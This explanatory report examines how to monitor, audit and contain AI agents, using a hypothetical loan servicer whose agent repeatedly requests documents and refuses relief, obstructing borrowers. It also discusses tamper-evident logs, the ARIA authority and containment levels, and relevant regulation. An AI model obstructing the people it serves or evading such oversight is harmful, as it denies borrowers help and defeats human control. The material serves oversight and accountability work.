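The servicer can best detect obstruction, because its files contain both the document requests and the abandoned applications. It can also compare groups A and B if it knows or estimates who belongs to each. But it can't count contacts from Ana's other creditors. If all three companies use the same model, the developer may process all 45 messages, but to link them it would have to recognise Ana in all three companies' data. Its contracts may forbid that, or forbid it to store the messages.

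Even one company's records may be scattered. Nian and colleagues note that when several companies run parts of a system, none of them may hold the complete trace. People also copy an agent's output into emails and reports without the details of how the agent produced it. At the servicer, an outside firm may keep the text messages while the agent's supplier keeps the agent's working notes.

### What does a usable record contain?

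In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues set five conditions for a record that can support a verdict on an agent's conduct:

| Condition | What an auditor needs to know | How the servicer's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | It notes a document request but not which document |
| Lifecycle coverage | The context | It omits a message that a check blocked before the agent tried again |
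| Policy checkability | Whether the agent followed the rules | It lacks the date when the payslips arrived |
| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | It names the texting tool but not the schedule that started it |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | A manager can rewrite the reasons for refusals |

If a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant log entries, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, no matter how many entries there are. To enforce a ban on repeat requests caused by the agent's own delays, the servicer needs to know when the payslips arrived, when they expired and when the agent took each step in between. It has to start recording those dates before it knows it will need them.

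Nian and colleagues grade log integrity from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. Level 1 prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. At level 2, each entry includes a fingerprint calculated from the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Level 3 adds digital signatures that an outsider can verify. None of these levels proves that the servicer recorded everything that happened.

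Investigators can sometimes recover part of a lost record. One method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, it matched 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers stripped out all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 21.5% to 24.5%, though other methods reached at most 4.2%. The method can't restore a missing date or repair an altered log.

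The supporting experiments all used the researchers' own tools, and the researchers have not yet audited a deployed system from start to finish. Their formal test applies to one run of an agent at a time, so to find a campaign, the servicer also needs something that links the runs, such as a loan number that every reminder program records.

### Linking records without exposing people

A file that joins Ana's debts, contacts and hardships would help a monitor protect her, but a collector could also use it to see when she is most likely to give in. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that institutions could repurpose discrimination-detection tools to watch their customers or workers.

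Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, was an early attempt to find patterns without people reading private conversations. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio then discards groups that come from too few accounts, so analysts see only broad patterns. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the company's rules.

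At the servicer, a tool like Clio might reveal that many conversations involve repeated requests for payslips. It would be much less useful for Daniel, the borrower who asked the agent for small concessions five times and was refused each time, because the rule that protects small groups would also hide his case.

Later systems have extended the idea. In 2025, Anthropic described a monitor for agents that operate computers. It summarises individual sessions and then summarises the summaries, to find harms that appear only in aggregate. The same year, Google researchers presented Urania, which summarises chatbot use with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that changing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

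Differential privacy adds random noise, which affects some measurements far more than others. Suppose the servicer publishes the number of approvals in each group with ε = 1, which requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. With 800 applicants in group A and 400 in group B, the noise would typically move the 20-point gap by only 0.4 points. But a published count of Ana's contacts would need enough noise to hide all 35 of them, making the count useless. Aggregate methods can therefore reveal a disparity while protecting privacy, but someone who wants to help Ana must be able to find her file.

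Ana's three creditors could instead send coded phone numbers to an independent organisation that counts contacts. An ordinary code would not protect her, because there are at most 10 billion ten-digit numbers and a computer can quickly try them all. A code that depends on a secret key is safer, but each creditor would still learn from an alert about the joint total that others are pursuing her.

### ARIA

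ARIA, the architecture that de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose for banks, connects monitoring to the power to restrict agents. It separates an agent's capability, meaning what it can do, from its authority, meaning what the company currently lets it do. The servicer could give the same agent different authority for different tasks:

| ARIA level | How much freedom the agent has | Possible use at the servicer |
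|---|---|---|
| L0, supervised | A person reviews every output first | Decisions under a new relief policy |
| L1, assisted | The agent proposes and a person approves | Refusals of relief |
| L2, monitored | The agent acts within tight limits under live monitoring | Document requests |
| L3, delegated | The agent acts within broad limits, with periodic audits | Routine reminders |
| L4, autonomous | People review exceptions afterwards | Questions about a loan balance |

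The researchers call these levels a simplification. A full profile would also cover how serious an action is, whether anyone can reverse it and how quickly a person could intervene. A good record can support a request for more authority, but a person has to approve the request. A violation or a worrying population-level statistic can reduce authority immediately.

Containment starts with closer monitoring. If that isn't enough, the company lowers the agent's authority, then moves it to an isolated environment, and finally shuts it down. ARIA also monitors how often agents come close to the limits of their authority, since doing so repeatedly may precede a violation.

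Each control has named owners. The business team that runs the agent is responsible for customers' outcomes, risk and compliance staff set policy and challenge the measurements, and internal auditors independently test the whole system of controls. Reviewers also need regular practice on realistic cases, because a credit analyst who has not made credit decisions for years may be unable to judge the agent's decisions.

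De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues offer ARIA as a research agenda. They have not validated it in production and do not claim that Santander uses it. Their evidence is the two simulations described earlier, including the one in which containment held the approval gap near its limit. They propose field trials to measure how often the system restricts agents by mistake, how long customers wait and how much business the bank loses. They want outside researchers to have the right to publish negative results, because a bank has an incentive to find that its own system works. They also warn that a company could adopt all the paperwork without the substance.

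### From alarm to remedy

The servicer's cumulative-sum chart triggered an alarm in week 7, when 12.8% of applicants had received three or more document requests. The team should first save the logs, the agent's instructions and the exact model version, because an update could erase evidence of the cause. It should then check whether the number is right. A change in how the log counts requests, or an influx of self-employed borrowers, could explain the rise.

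While that work continues, the servicer can require a person to approve any third document request. At 460 applications a week, that person would review about 59 files, which would take about 15 hours at 15 minutes each. If the alarm is false and the true rate is still 10%, the number would be about 46. The agent can continue to approve relief. Shutting it down completely would stop those approvals too, which would harm borrowers.

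Investigators can then read a sample of files, rerun the agent on some of them with different instructions, and look for a cause in the agent's target, its data or a manager's orders. Each step needs an owner and a deadline, or the response may take months, as it did with the English hospital alarms.

Fixing the agent does not help the people it has already harmed. In the trial of the payslip requirement, 75 applicants gave up when they had to send fresh payslips. About 65 of them would otherwise have continued, but nobody can tell which ones. The servicer should offer to reopen all 75 applications, using the documents it already has, and refund any late fees that relief would have prevented. Making applicants prove that the payslip requirement caused them to quit would put another obstacle in their way.

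The credit-record rule needs a different remedy. Because of it, 192 applicants from group B and 128 from group A were refused. Short records were unrelated to risk in either group, so the servicer should review all 320 applicants. This would help group B more without making anyone's result depend on group membership.

The last step is to change the rule, for which ARIA requires evidence, an owner's approval and a plan for reversing the change. The servicer can replay old applications under the new rule to check that it hasn't just moved the delay, say from payslips to bank statements.

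### When should a company act before it knows the cause?

A temporary restriction costs something even if the alarm is right. It is worthwhile when:

probability that the alarm is right × harm prevented > cost of the restriction

Suppose pausing optional messages to one borrower for two days costs $4 in delayed payments and would prevent $100 of harm if the pressure is real. The pause is worthwhile if the alarm is more than 4% likely to be right. In the first scoring example, 29% of alarms were right, so the servicer should pause first and investigate afterwards. If only one campaign in 10,000 is harmful and 0.4% of alarms are right, the servicer should read the file before deciding whether to pause.

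The cause matters little when deciding whether to pause, because the harm to the borrower is the same whatever the cause and a pause is easy to reverse. Stronger measures need better evidence. Dismissing a manager, for example, requires proof of what that manager did, which an alarm can't provide.

The formula also doesn't show who bears the losses from responding to an alarm. If the servicer freezes all relief decisions during an investigation, borrowers with strong applications wait for help and may fall further behind. It is fairer for the servicer to bear these losses, because it chose to use the agent and can improve the monitor. It could suspend interest and late fees while applicants wait, which would also give it a reason to investigate quickly.

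### Monitoring and record-keeping duties

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties, but many do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarizes the duties of companies that use high-risk AI systems. They must provide competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if they do not know the cause.

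Article 72 applies to providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. Providers must collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, including how it interacts with other AI systems where relevant. This is close to campaign-level monitoring, although providers depend partly on data from the companies that use the system.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 26 applies to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The amended text gives no separate date for Article 72, so that article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify these systems as high-risk do not apply until December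 2027, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect on them before then.

On 17 April 2026, three US federal banking agencies issued new guidance on model risk, known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* advises banks to monitor models after deployment and to assess risk in aggregate, including interactions between models and their reliance on the same data. That advice would suit the problem of 200 scoring components that react to one signal, but the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. It is also unenforceable, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, though regulators can still act on violations of law and on unsafe practices that result from poor risk management.

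The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners reviewing banks' AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence". The framework suggests judging an agent by the consequences of failure rather than its sophistication, since a simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced one that drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers accountable owners, containment, remediation and rare events that could cause serious harm, but sets no requirements for banks. The invented servicer is not a bank, so these documents would affect it mainly through the banks whose loans it collects.

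New York City requires employers to measure outcomes, though only for employment decisions. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless the tool has had an independent bias audit in the past year. Employers must notify candidates about the tool and publish a summary of the audit that includes adverse impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

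In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. An employer without a report may still be complying, because New York City's law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Enforcement was weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

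### Are these duties too weak or too expensive?

Local Law 144 is strong evidence that they are too weak. If a company can privately decide that a duty does not apply to it, outsiders can't distinguish compliance from evasion. The American rules for banks have a larger gap. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that SR 26-2 leaves bankers to work out the risks of agentic AI for themselves. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

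The European log requirement may also fail to preserve evidence of long campaigns. The agent refused Daniel five times over a year, so a company that kept logs for only six months might have deleted the earliest refusals before the last one. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, the requirement covers only logs under the company's control, so it may not cover records held by an outside texting firm. Companies may lack evidence even of basic oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that some rely on an organisation chart when they need a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happened.

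The argument against heavy duties is that they can keep useful systems from customers. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House science office that clearer model-risk guidance would reduce barriers to AI adoption, although it considered the old guidance an effective foundation. The OCC expects well-controlled AI to lower costs and widen access to financial services. Premature rules can also waste money. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU postponed its requirements partly so that companies would have standards and guidelines first.

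The cost of a duty depends largely on what it requires. Recording three more dates for each document costs little, and nobody can investigate obstruction without them. But a small servicer could need years of data to run formal tests for small disparities. A regulator could require every company to keep usable records and show what it did after each alarm, and require the statistical tests only from companies with enough decisions to support them. It could also pool records from small servicers that use the same agent, which would reveal patterns that none of them could find alone.
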